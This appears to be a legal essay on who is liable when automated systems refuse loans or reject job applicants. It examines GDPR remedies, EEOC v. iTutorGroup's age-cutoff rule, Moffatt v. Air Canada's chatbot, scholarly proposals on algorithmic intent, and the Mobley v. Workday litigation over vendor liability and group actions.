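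But a justification can meet such standards without describing how the decision was really made. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, language models gave reasons of this kind for rejecting some candidates. Górski partly avoids this problem by asking for both a justification and a technical explanation, so an investigator can at least compare the two.

Other critics think that the law already demands too much. Besides the complaint about a double standard, Huang and Grote discuss the doubt that ordinary people know enough statistics to interpret the explanations they receive. Letting applicants test specific changes partly answers this doubt, because a borrower doesn't need statistics to understand that she would have got the loan if not for someone else's unpaid bill.

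### What a refused applicant can claim

CK sought information, but people can also sue for compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. It covers damage caused by a breach of the regulation, including non-financial harm such as distress. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that the claimant must prove a breach, actual damage and a causal link between them, but that the damage doesn't have to be serious.

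Causation is likely to be the main difficulty in scoring cases. If a bureau calculates a score lawfully but fails to explain it, the failure comes after the refusal and can't have caused it. The applicant might recover something for the distress of not knowing why she was refused, but probably not the extra cost of a more expensive loan. She would have a better chance of recovering that cost if she argued that the score itself was unlawful, because the data were wrong or the bureau had no valid exception under Article 22. She would still have to show that she would otherwise have got the original loan. If the bureau and the lender are both responsible for damage from the same processing, she can recover the full amount from either.

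A typical claim would be too small to justify an individual lawsuit, so group actions matter. Under an EU directive that has applied since 2023, approved organizations such as consumer associations can sue over GDPR breaches on behalf of many consumers, seeking compensation as well as an order to stop the breach. Austria and Germany require each consumer to opt in. Individuals can also authorize a nonprofit group to bring GDPR complaints for them. Rejected job applicants may have to rely on this route, because it is doubtful that they count as consumers.

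The EU's revised Product Liability Directive offers little help to someone refused a loan because of a faulty scoring model. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. But it compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Under its preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create liability by themselves. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk AI systems and prove that they caused harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Someone refused a loan is left with Article 82 and national law on contracts, negligence and discrimination.

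## iTutorGroup: why the firm answers and not an individual

An applicant who can prove that an automated refusal was unlawful still needs someone to sue. In the United States that is nearly always the company, even if one of its employees wrote the rule the software applied. The alleged rule in iTutorGroup, the best-known American settlement over automated hiring, was simple enough for anyone to understand.

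### Two applications a day apart

iTutorGroup was the brand name of three linked companies that hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In early 2020 Wendy Pincus, who was over 55, applied to be a tutor and gave her real date of birth. The software rejected her immediately. About a day later, according to HR Dive's summary of the complaint, she sent the same information with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

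Pincus complained to the EEOC, which sued the three companies under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act after failing to reach an agreement with them. The EEOC (2022) alleged that they had programmed the software to reject older applicants and had turned away more than 200 people. The alleged rule fits on one line:

reject if (woman and age ≥ 55) or (man and age ≥ 60)

These were also the retirement ages in China at the time for women in office jobs and for men, which may be where the numbers came from. The case often appears in lists of AI lawsuits, but comparing an applicant's age with a cutoff doesn't require a learned model.

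The companies denied all the allegations and argued that their tutors were independent contractors, whom the age statute does not protect. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, the two sides planned to investigate the tutors' employment status first and the rejections second. They settled before the second stage, when lawyers could have asked who wrote the rule.

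*Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* (2023) is a consent decree, a settlement that a judge adopts as an order, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York. The three defendants, all companies, admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay $365,000 to rejected applicants, or about $1,800 each if 200 people shared it equally. They may not screen American applicants by age or sex, or ask for a date of birth before offering a job. They had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so most of their other promises apply only if they start again. They would then have to invite the rejected applicants to reapply, interview everyone who reapplied, and give the EEOC a detailed explanation for each person they still turned down. The decree lasts until at least September 2028.

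### If nobody had written the rule

If the case had gone to trial, proof that the rule existed would have been nearly enough to prove intent. The Supreme Court held in Trans World Airlines v. Thurston (1985) that a plaintiff with direct evidence of age discrimination does not have to go through the McDonnell Douglas steps. A line of code that compares an applicant's age with 55 is direct evidence. The Court held in a 1991 case, about a battery maker that barred fertile women from jobs involving lead, that a policy that openly sorts people by sex is disparate treatment even if the employer meant well.

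Suppose instead that the companies had trained a model on the records of earlier applicants to predict whom their recruiters would interview. Because the recruiters had avoided older people, the model would give the same 200 applicants low scores. Nobody at the companies would have chosen an age limit or known that the model had learned one.

If the date of birth was among the inputs, the disparate treatment claim is weaker but still credible. An expert can rerun the model with a different birth date and show that age changed the result, and the companies chose to supply that input. The claim is weaker still if the model received only the year of each applicant's degree. In Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins (1993), a company had fired a 62-year-old a few weeks before his pension rights took effect. The Supreme Court held that years of service are distinct from age, so a decision based on them is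 not necessarily age discrimination, though it can be if the employer uses them as a stand-in for age. The model might use the degree year as a stand-in for age, but nobody at the companies would have intended it to.

The applicants would also probably get less money. The age statute doubles back pay if the violation was willful, meaning the employer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the possibility. That finding is an obvious risk for a manager who approves a written age limit, but not for one who bought a model without knowing what it had learned, at least until someone complains.

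A disparate impact claim is least affected by the change, because it never required intent. But federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that this part of the age statute protects existing employees and not applicants. The EEOC also no longer investigates on the basis of disparate impact, so it would probably not bring the iTutorGroup case today if a model had learned the rule.

Pincus's second application worked as a test because a single fact decided the result. Otherwise, she might not have discovered the problem. If a later birth date raised the claims handler's score from 0.41 to 0.47, still below the insurer's cut-off, the handler would be refused both times and wrongly conclude that her age had made no difference.

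### Why the company pays for its employees

Employers have long had to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, under a doctrine called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). The doctrine emerged to hold powerful people accountable for those they controlled, according to *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020). The usual justifications are that the employer controls the employee's work and benefits from it. The employer can also usually afford to pay.

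In hiring, the connection is even closer. The Supreme Court explained in Burlington Industries v. Ellerth (1998) that decisions such as firing someone or refusing a promotion are official acts of the company, because a supervisor can make them only with the company's authority. The same reasoning should cover a rejection sent by the company's software, since only iTutorGroup could refuse Pincus a job there.

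Title VII defines "employer" to include the employer's agents, and a reader could take this to mean that supervisors are personally liable. Federal appeals courts have rejected that reading. In Miller v. Maxwell's International (1993), the court in San Francisco pointed out that Congress had exempted businesses with fewer than 15 employees from Title VII, and fewer than 20 from the age statute. It thought Congress would hardly have spared small businesses the cost of these lawsuits while exposing individual employees to it. The appeals court in New York later added an argument from the limits on damages, which Congress set in 1991. They rise with the size of the company, from $50,000 to $300,000, and there is no figure for an individual. On this view, the word "agent" only makes the company responsible for what its agents do. (The same word is central to the claim against the hiring software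 vendor Workday.)

The judges in Miller expected a company that had paid damages to correct the employee responsible, so they were not worried that supervisors would discriminate freely. Their reasoning assumes that an employee was responsible for the discrimination.

### Where applicants can sue an individual

Section 1981, an 1866 civil rights statute, gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens have. It covers employment contracts, and courts let applicants sue individuals who took part in the discrimination. It applies to companies of any size and does not cap damages. But it covers race, not age or sex, and the applicant must prove that the discrimination was intentional and that she would have got the job if not for her race.

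State and local laws vary on whether individuals can be sued for discrimination at work. New York City's human rights law forbids discrimination by an employer "or an employee or agent thereof", so an applicant can sue a recruiter for the recruiter's own discriminatory conduct. New Jersey allows claims against people who aid or abet an employer's discrimination. California's Supreme Court held in 1998 that supervisors are not personally liable for discriminatory personnel decisions, although they can be liable for harassment.

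Under Section 1981, an engineer who wrote a rule to exclude Black applicants would be an obvious defendant. If a model learned the same pattern and nobody noticed, no individual had the required intent. The company can still face a disparate impact claim, so the absence of a human rule-writer weakens the case against individuals more than the case against the company.

### What is missing without an employee

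In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the economist Shruti Rajagopalan observes that non-human legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through officeholders whom the law could "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". Rajagopalan is concerned with AI agents that may have no identifiable human behind them. A hiring model is an easier case because the applicant knows which company rejected her, but she still can't question whoever made the decision.

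Federal procedure partly makes up for the missing witness. A lawyer can require a company to choose someone to testify on its behalf, and that person must prepare by collecting what the company knows. This works well for dates, contracts and test results, but not for facts that nobody at the company knows, such as why the model gave one applicant a score of 0.41.

Intent is harder to prove when software makes the decision, because there is no manager whose stated reason a jury could disbelieve. The jury can look for a motive only in the company's earlier choices, such as which records it used and whether it ignored warnings.

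Threatening dismissal doesn't work on a model, but a company can retrain the model or switch it off, which corrects every future decision at once. Firing one prejudiced recruiter would leave any others in place. But someone has to notice the problem first, which may be harder with a model. Colleagues may hear a recruiter say that older people can't learn the software, whereas a model's bias shows up only if someone compares its results.

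### The airline's chatbot

A company might go further and argue that it isn't responsible for its software at all. Air Canada came close to this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but according to the page it linked to, the airline did not grant the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied in time and got no refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

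Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He added that customers should not have to check one page against another.

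The phrase about a separate legal entity was Rivers's summary. Air Canada's own argument, that it was not liable for what its agents and servants said, was arguably worse. Companies generally are liable for them, so the argument would have failed even if Moffatt had been chatting with an employee. The airline had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not bind other courts, and the airline, represented by an employee, offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked. In a comment on the case, Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools, which seems right. Colorado and Connecticut have since dealt with the "AI did it" defense by statute.

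Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers only had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not whether the chatbot or anyone at Air Canada had meant to mislead. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) criticizes the "technological exceptionalism" of scholars who assume that AI upsets ordinary liability rules. The chatbot case supports that criticism for claims based on carelessness, but disparate treatment is a harder problem because it requires a motive.

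### Treating the model as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has tried to close this gap in a series of papers. The first, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), warned that companies could become increasingly immune from liability as they automate, because the law defines a company's misconduct through that of its employees. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) argued that control and benefit, the two reasons for holding a company responsible for its employees, also apply to its algorithms. *Employed Algorithms* (2022) turned this into a test. A company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it, and the company is then liable as if the algorithm were a human employee.

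The tutoring companies would meet this test if they had used a learned model, because they would have picked the records, set the cut-off, kept the power to switch the model off and saved the cost of recruiters. But this would help the applicants less than it first appears, because the test only makes the rejection the company's act, which it already was under the reasoning in Ellerth. A rejection by a human employee is disparate treatment only if age was a reason for it, and a model has no reasons of the kind a jury looks for.

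To establish the mental state, Diamantis relies on his 2020 proposal that courts infer it from a pattern of harmful conduct, whether people or software produced the pattern. American courts already do something similar. The Supreme Court said in Hazelwood School District v. United States (1977) that a gross statistical disparity alone can sometimes be enough for initial proof of deliberate discrimination. The employer can then offer an innocent explanation, and it has quite a good one if the model learned the pattern without anyone knowing. Diamantis's proposal would presumably rule out that explanation.

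This seems fair for a model that rejects everyone over 55. It is less clearly fair for the insurer's model in the first section, which passed fewer older applicants but may have been predicting job performance accurately. Under disparate impact law the insurer could try to prove that it was, but it might lose that chance if a court treated the pattern itself as intent.

In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) set out criteria for making a third party pay for an algorithm's harm and found that most existing liability models fail them. In *Reasonable AI*, he proposed a negligence standard that does not require a mental state. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injuries at a higher rate than all people and AI systems doing the same thing combined.

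Suppose people drive 90 million miles with 4 crashes per million, and software drives 10 million with 2 per million. The combined rate is (360 + 20) / 100 = 3.8, so a system with 3 crashes per million miles passes. If software later drives the 90 million miles and people the 10 million, the combined rate falls to (40 + 180) / 100 = 2.2, and the same system counts as negligent. The standard becomes stricter as the technology improves. It would be hard to use in hiring, where nobody records how many good applicants a recruiter or a model wrongly rejects.

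### Reasonable care in place of intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts should stop looking for the software's state of mind, and that companies should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with a program. They suggest that courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Alternatively, where a person would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, courts could ask whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care.

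One argument for judging programs without regard to intent is that courts consider people's mental states partly to protect their freedom. A speaker who might be punished for an innocent mistake may keep quiet, so the Supreme Court requires proof of a guilty mind before a state can punish someone for a threat. A program has no such freedom, and fear of punishment can't keep it quiet.

Ayres and Balkin apply the two methods to defamation and copyright but not to discrimination, where the methods would have very different effects. The presumption about foreseeable consequences conflicts with how American courts define discriminatory intent. Massachusetts once gave military veterans priority for state jobs, and almost all the veterans were men. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that this was not intentional discrimination, because the state had acted despite the harm to women, not because of it.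 If courts presumed that a hiring model intended every foreseeable result, an employer could be liable for using a model to apply a policy that a human clerk could lawfully apply. Ayres and Balkin wanted to prevent companies from gaining an advantage by automating, but the presumption would put companies that automate at a disadvantage.

A standard of reasonable care fits better. A court could ask whether the tutoring companies had removed the date of birth, compared pass rates by age before using the model, and kept checking afterward. Those comparisons take little work, and a company that never made them would lose even if nobody there knew about the pattern. But the federal statute forbids refusing to hire someone "because of" age and does not mention carelessness, so a legislature would probably have to create the duty.

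In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of the view that AI cannot have intentions because it lacks mental states. They consider this view mistaken because courts have always inferred intent from conduct and even convict corporations, which have no minds. But they overstate the disagreement. Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to programs where necessary, and all four would hold people and companies responsible without making the software a legal person.

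Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding whether to treat a system's behavior as intentional: its autonomy, its persistence toward a goal, whether its design invites people to rely on it, its opacity, and the setting in which a company uses it. To test persistence, they asked an AI agent 50 times to build web software while they broke its tools and files. It never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. This is fair evidence of purposeful behavior in an agent that plans, but a hiring model that calculates one score per applicant does nothing comparable. Only opacity and the setting of use clearly apply to such a model.

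Their suggestion about opacity is more useful here. If a company controls a system and can't explain what it did, a court could draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the company. Rivers drew one in Moffatt's case when Air Canada failed to show what the bereavement fare would have been. The inference makes sense against an employer that deleted its logs or never tested its model, but less so against one that hands over everything and still can't explain a complicated score, because that employer has hidden nothing.

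In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law. Such an agent might have refused to apply iTutorGroup's alleged age limits. It would help less with a learned pattern of discrimination, because it would first have to detect the pattern.

### Blame on the nearest person

Some proposals for keeping a human involved create a different danger, that the human operator will take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator to the part of a car built to absorb a crash, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

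One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the gauge they used instead misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

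Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She bore some blame, since she had apparently been looking down before the crash. But Diamantis points out that people who monitor a self-driving car predictably lose concentration, and the company had designed her job.

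A recruiter who approves a model's ranking is in a similar position. She may have a minute for each applicant and see a score without knowing how the model reached it. If the employer says that a person made the final decision, she has to defend it at a deposition. Her employer can fire her, and in New York City a rejected applicant can try to sue her. The federal rule against individual liability prevents a company from making a recruiter who clicked "approve" pay the damages, although it also looks lenient toward people who discriminate.

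*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) proposes shifting liability from the people who supervise an AI system's individual decisions to people outside that process. In hiring, these would include the engineers who chose the training data and the executives who bought the model without testing it.

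## Workday: suing the vendor, and suing as a group

The engineers who choose a hiring model's training data often work for a vendor rather than the employer that rejects the applicant. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued a vendor, Workday, but no employer, over a long run of rejections. Workday rents out software that companies use to collect, process and screen job applications. Mobley v. Workday is still undecided, but Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco has ruled that a vendor can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. She has also ruled, provisionally, that people who applied to different companies can sue together.

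### More than 100 rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. Lin summarized his allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and had been rejected every time. He found jobs on sites such as LinkedIn, followed links to a Workday platform on the employer's website, and submitted a résumé showing that he graduated in 1995. Many employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, on which he alleges people with depression or anxiety are likely to do worse.

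One rejection was for a job at Hewlett Packard with much the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another job, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50. A recruiter was probably not reading applications at that hour, but the timing doesn't show what kind of software rejected him. A learned model might have given him a low score, or the system might have applied a simple requirement that Unum had set, such as a license he lacked, and much of the case depends on which of these happened.

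Mobley claimed that Workday had intentionally discriminated by race and age. He also claimed that its tools had a disparate impact by race, age and disability, whatever Workday intended. He sued under Title VII, Section 1981, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

### The features in dispute

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes two of the several optional features at issue in the lawsuit. Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills in a job posting, compares them with those in an application, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley alleges that Workday Assessment Connector can detect that an employer disfavors members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday's lawyers told the court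 that Assessment Connector only connects employers to other companies' AI tools, but they offered no evidence of this.

In 2024 Workday bought HiredScore, whose Spotlight feature also rates how well an application fits a job and whose Fetch feature finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Workday argued that both features should be kept out of the case because HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms. Judge Lin added them in July 2025 and left that objection for a later stage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

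No court has found that any of these features puts applicants at a disadvantage by race, age or disability. Comparing skills could have a disparate impact if, for example, older applicants describe the same skills in older terms. A tool that learned from a company's existing staff could cause a disparate impact more directly, by favoring people who resemble a young workforce.

### Why Workday is not an employment agency

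Federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and a software company is not obviously either. Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), Mobley had not said whether the tools screened people by the employer's criteria, Workday's algorithms or both. Lin let him add facts and legal theories, and he filed again a month later.

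The statutes define an employment agency as someone who regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer". The EEOC, which supported Mobley before it retreated from disparate impact, argued that Workday met this definition by screening and referring applicants, according to Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Lin disagreed in July 2024. She reasoned that procuring employees means finding them, but Mobley had found the jobs himself and had no contact with Workday until he decided to apply. Screening people who have already applied, she reasoned, is part of the employer's own job.

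### Why it could be an agent

That last point helped Mobley with his other theory. All three employment statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In Miller v. Maxwell's International, the appeals court in San Francisco had refused to hold supervisors personally liable as agents, and Workday argued at the hearing that the same reasoning should protect vendors. Workday read the phrase as only making employers responsible for what their agents do.

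Lin ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late and that the argument was wrong anyway. The judges' reasons in Miller did not apply to Workday, which is not an individual with limited resources. According to Mobley, Workday's customers also do not tightly control its tools, so they might be unable to correct the tools the way an employer can correct a supervisor.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor secretly designed a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers using it didn't know. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be.

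Under the rule Lin adopted, a vendor is an agent if an employer has handed it a function that employers traditionally perform. She relied partly on a 1982 decision about an outside administrator that calculated pensions from mortality tables and paid women less than men. The appeals court in New York had held the administrator liable because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it, without considering how it did the calculations. Lin thought it would make no sense for the administrator to avoid liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

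Rejecting applicants is plainly something employers do. Mobley quoted Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and described rejections that arrived in the middle of the night. Because Lin had to assume at this stage that his factual allegations were true, she ruled only that he had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent, without deciding whether it was.

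### Spreadsheets and screening tools

Under Lin's ruling, a software supplier is not an employer's agent if its program takes no part in deciding whom to reject. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, and neither is the email provider that delivers the rejections. Mobley, however, alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way".

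The alleged rule in the iTutorGroup case illustrates this distinction. If the tutoring companies had typed their age limits into rented software, the vendor would have been in the same position as the spreadsheet maker. If the vendor's model had learned to favor younger tutors, the vendor would have contributed something the companies never specified. A learned model therefore makes the vendor easier to sue, although it makes the employer's intent harder to prove, as in the previous section.

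Real products combine the two. An employer might use a model's grade but choose the skills to look for and add a requirement of its own. Lin has not said how much the vendor must contribute to become an agent. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, would look at how much weight the vendor's output carries in the decision, so the law would not cover a vendor that supplies a database with no scoring.

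Chang also tries to solve a problem the July 2024 ruling left open. The common law of agency generally requires the principal, here the employer, to have a right to control the agent. Employers can't see the rules inside Workday's models, so Workday could claim to be an independent contractor. Chang answers that a right to control counts even if nobody exercises it, and that employers can still turn off or reconfigure features, audit results, override individual decisions or end the contract. The common law also treats professionals as agents even though their clients can't direct their professional judgment.

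This answer is persuasive, but it fits awkwardly with Lin's treatment of Miller, where she relied on the customers' lack of tight control. Mobley needs customers to have partial control, because Workday looks like a spreadsheet maker if they control everything and an independent contractor if they control nothing. Their control may well be partial, since an employer can choose whether to use a grade but not how the software calculates it.

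### What 100 rejections can show

Lin also allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. She thought Mobley's record made it plausible that a common component of Workday's tools was harming people like him. She considered his record comparable to one employer turning away more than 100 qualified applicants with his characteristics.

That is a low standard, and the rejections would be weak evidence at a trial. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications, or 7.6 percent. If each application independently had that chance, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be

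0.924¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00037,

or about 1 in 2,700. This would be very bad luck for one person. But if a million people each sent 100 applications, about 370 of them would fail every time by luck alone. For someone with half the average chance, because of strong competition or a poorly written résumé, the probability rises to about 1 in 50. People also stop applying once they find a job, so those with the longest lists of applications will tend to be those who kept failing. To prove a disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare the results of many people of different races and ages.

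Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims. He argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but intentional discrimination requires more than knowing that a practice harms a group. Lin said he could ask to restore these claims if discovery produced evidence of intent. She also dismissed a claim that Workday had aided its customers' discrimination under California law, because Mobley had not identified any employer that discriminated or explained how Workday knew about the discrimination.

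### The question missing from Wal-Mart v. Dukes

If many rejected applicants sue together, they can share the cost of lawyers and experts. In an ordinary class action, a judge must certify the class. To get certification, the plaintiffs must show, among other things, that the members' claims have a question in common.

The Supreme Court made suing as a group harder in Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes in 2011. A few women wanted to represent about 1.5 million current and former employees who, they said, had lost pay and promotions because of their sex. Wal-Mart had a written policy against discrimination, but it left most pay and promotion decisions to managers in about 3,400 stores. The Court held, five to four, that the class had no common question. It required a question whose answer would resolve an issue central to every member's claim "in one stroke". Whether the employer discriminated was too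 general, because every discrimination case raises that question.

The majority thought each woman needed to know why she had lost out, and thousands of managers might have had different reasons. A sociologist testified for the women that Wal-Mart's culture made it vulnerable to bias, but could not say whether stereotypes affected 0.5 percent of decisions or 95 percent. The women offered about 120 personal accounts, roughly one for every 12,500 members of the class. National statistics were not enough either, because a few very unequal regions or stores could have produced the overall gap.

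The Court said that if an employer used a biased test on all its applicants, everyone the test might have harmed could sue as a class. Whether the test is biased has the same answer for all of them, and an expert can find it by examining the test and its results.

A hiring model looks much like such a test. If the same weights score every applicant, a penalty for a career gap works the same way in Ohio as in Texas, and no expert has to ask thousands of managers how they made their decisions. The earlier sections treated a model's lack of reasons as an obstacle to proving motive, but it can help a group claim based on disparate impact, because the model applies one rule where Wal-Mart's managers may have applied thousands.

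But the common rule covers only the scoring. Suppose two employers receive grades from the same feature. One interviews only people graded "strong", while the other's recruiters ignore the grades and read every résumé. The model grades applicants to both companies in the same way, but only the first employer's applicants lose interviews because of it. A class of everyone with a low grade would therefore share a question about the model, but whether the grade affected a member's chance of a job would depend on the employer.

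### Opting in and staying in

The federal age claim follows a separate procedure because the Age Discrimination in Employment Act uses the group-suit rules of a wage law, the Fair Labor Standards Act. People over 40 have to proceed as a collective, which each person must join individually. Mobley and the other named plaintiffs are also seeking ordinary class actions.

| | Collective action | Class action |
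|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People who file a form to join | Everyone who fits the definition, though members can usually leave a suit for damages |
| What members must share | They must be "similarly situated" | A common question and, in most suits for damages, common questions that outweigh individual ones |
| When the judge decides | Provisionally, on the allegations, and again after discovery | Usually once, after discovery |
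| Someone who does nothing | Is not bound by the result and gets no money | Is bound by the result and may get money |

The difference greatly affects how many people take part. Workday warned in 2025 that notices about the age claim could reach hundreds of millions of potential plaintiffs. By November 2026, a little over 15,000 people had joined. Many people won't join a lawsuit over a job they barely remember applying for, especially if they don't know that a model assessed them. In a class action for damages, they are included unless they ask to leave, so certification would put far more pressure on Workday to settle.

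### The May 2025 order

In May 2025 Lin provisionally certified a collective of people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and had not been recommended by the software. The ruling directly allowed them only to receive a notice inviting them to join. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called it the first ruling of its kind over AI in hiring, but noted that judges grant this kind of certification almost routinely.

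Workday argued that Mobley should have to produce more evidence than usual because the two sides had already exchanged some documents. Lin refused, because she would have had to guess how much important evidence was still missing, and a company could have gained by withholding it until after her decision. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), written by lawyers who defend employers, objects that she gave more weight to Mobley's claims about the products than to Workday's evidence. Courts largely do this at the first stage, however, and Workday's evidence consisted of extracts from the plaintiffs' testimony, four written answers and one declaration.

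Workday also claimed that it did not recommend anyone, so the collective had no members. Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations". An applicant whom Candidate Skills Match graded "low" could count as someone the software had not recommended, even if a person at the hiring company sent the rejection.

The main dispute was about uniformity. Workday said that customers could turn its features off and that the effects of Workday Assessment Connector would depend on each customer's existing staff. Lin answered that the collective covered only people whom the AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened. It excluded anyone rejected solely under an employer's own criteria, like the applicants in her spreadsheet example. On varying effects, she observed that some parts of a large organization nearly always show less disparity than others. She cited a case in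 which the court let women at Costco use national promotion figures, even though some regions showed no gap, because top management set the company's promotion practices.

Lin thought that if employers' preferences, rather than Workday's algorithms, caused the disparity, evidence about how the system worked could show this for everyone at once. That is convincing for a feature that works the same way everywhere, but less so for one that adapts to each customer, because Costco's regions belonged to one company with one set of practices, while Workday's customers are separate companies with their own. Lin allowed Workday to raise the point again after discovery.

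Workday's last objection was that the plaintiffs were not qualified for every job they applied for and had sometimes got interviews. Judge Lin replied that disparate impact law protects the chance to compete on equal terms, so even an unqualified applicant can ask a court to stop a biased practice. Applicants who want damages may have to prove more. She suggested deciding first whether the tools were unlawful and then considering damages person by person.

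### What counts as a recommendation

Lin told the two sides to work out which grades counted as recommendations. This sounds like a detail, but it could change the statistics. Suppose Candidate Skills Match grades 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 who are 40 or over:

| Grade | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 300 | 210 |
| Good | 300 | 320 |
| Fair | 250 | 280 |
| Low | 150 | 190 |

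If only a grade of "strong" counts as a recommendation, the software recommends 30 percent of the younger group and 21 percent of the older, a ratio of 0.70. If "good" also counts, it recommends 60 and 53 percent, a ratio of 0.88. Under the four-fifths rule, used here as a rough guide, the same grades suggest a disparate impact under the first definition but not the second.

The best definition would depend on how employers used the grades. If recruiters read only the "strong" applications, a "good" grade is effectively a rejection. But employers probably differ in how they use the grades, and the more the definition depends on each employer's practices, the less uniform the collective becomes.

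### Whether rejected applicants can bring the age claim

Workday also tried to have the age claim dismissed. The relevant provision of the age statute forbids an employer to classify "his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities or harm that person's "status as an employee" because of age. The federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that these words cover only people who already work for the employer. In the 2019 Chicago case, the court ruled that a 58-year-old applicant could not use disparate impact to challenge a company's advertisement for a lawyer with no more than seven years' experience.

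Supporters of that reading also note that Congress added applicants to the matching part of Title VII in 1972 but never to the age statute. Opponents point to the words "any individual" and note that the Supreme Court had already applied nearly identical wording in Title VII to hiring in Griggs, a year before the change. Opponents have the better argument about the law's purpose, since a law against age discrimination would do little for older job seekers if employers could use any neutral rule that excluded them.

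Lin sided with the applicants on March 6, 2026. According to HR Dive, Workday had relied on failed attempts in Congress to add applicants to the statute, but Lin noted that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. Workday also cited Loper Bright v. Raimondo, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended the rule requiring judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Lin answered that the earlier California decision she was following had not depended on that rule. Judges may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and she was persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding view that applicants are covered.

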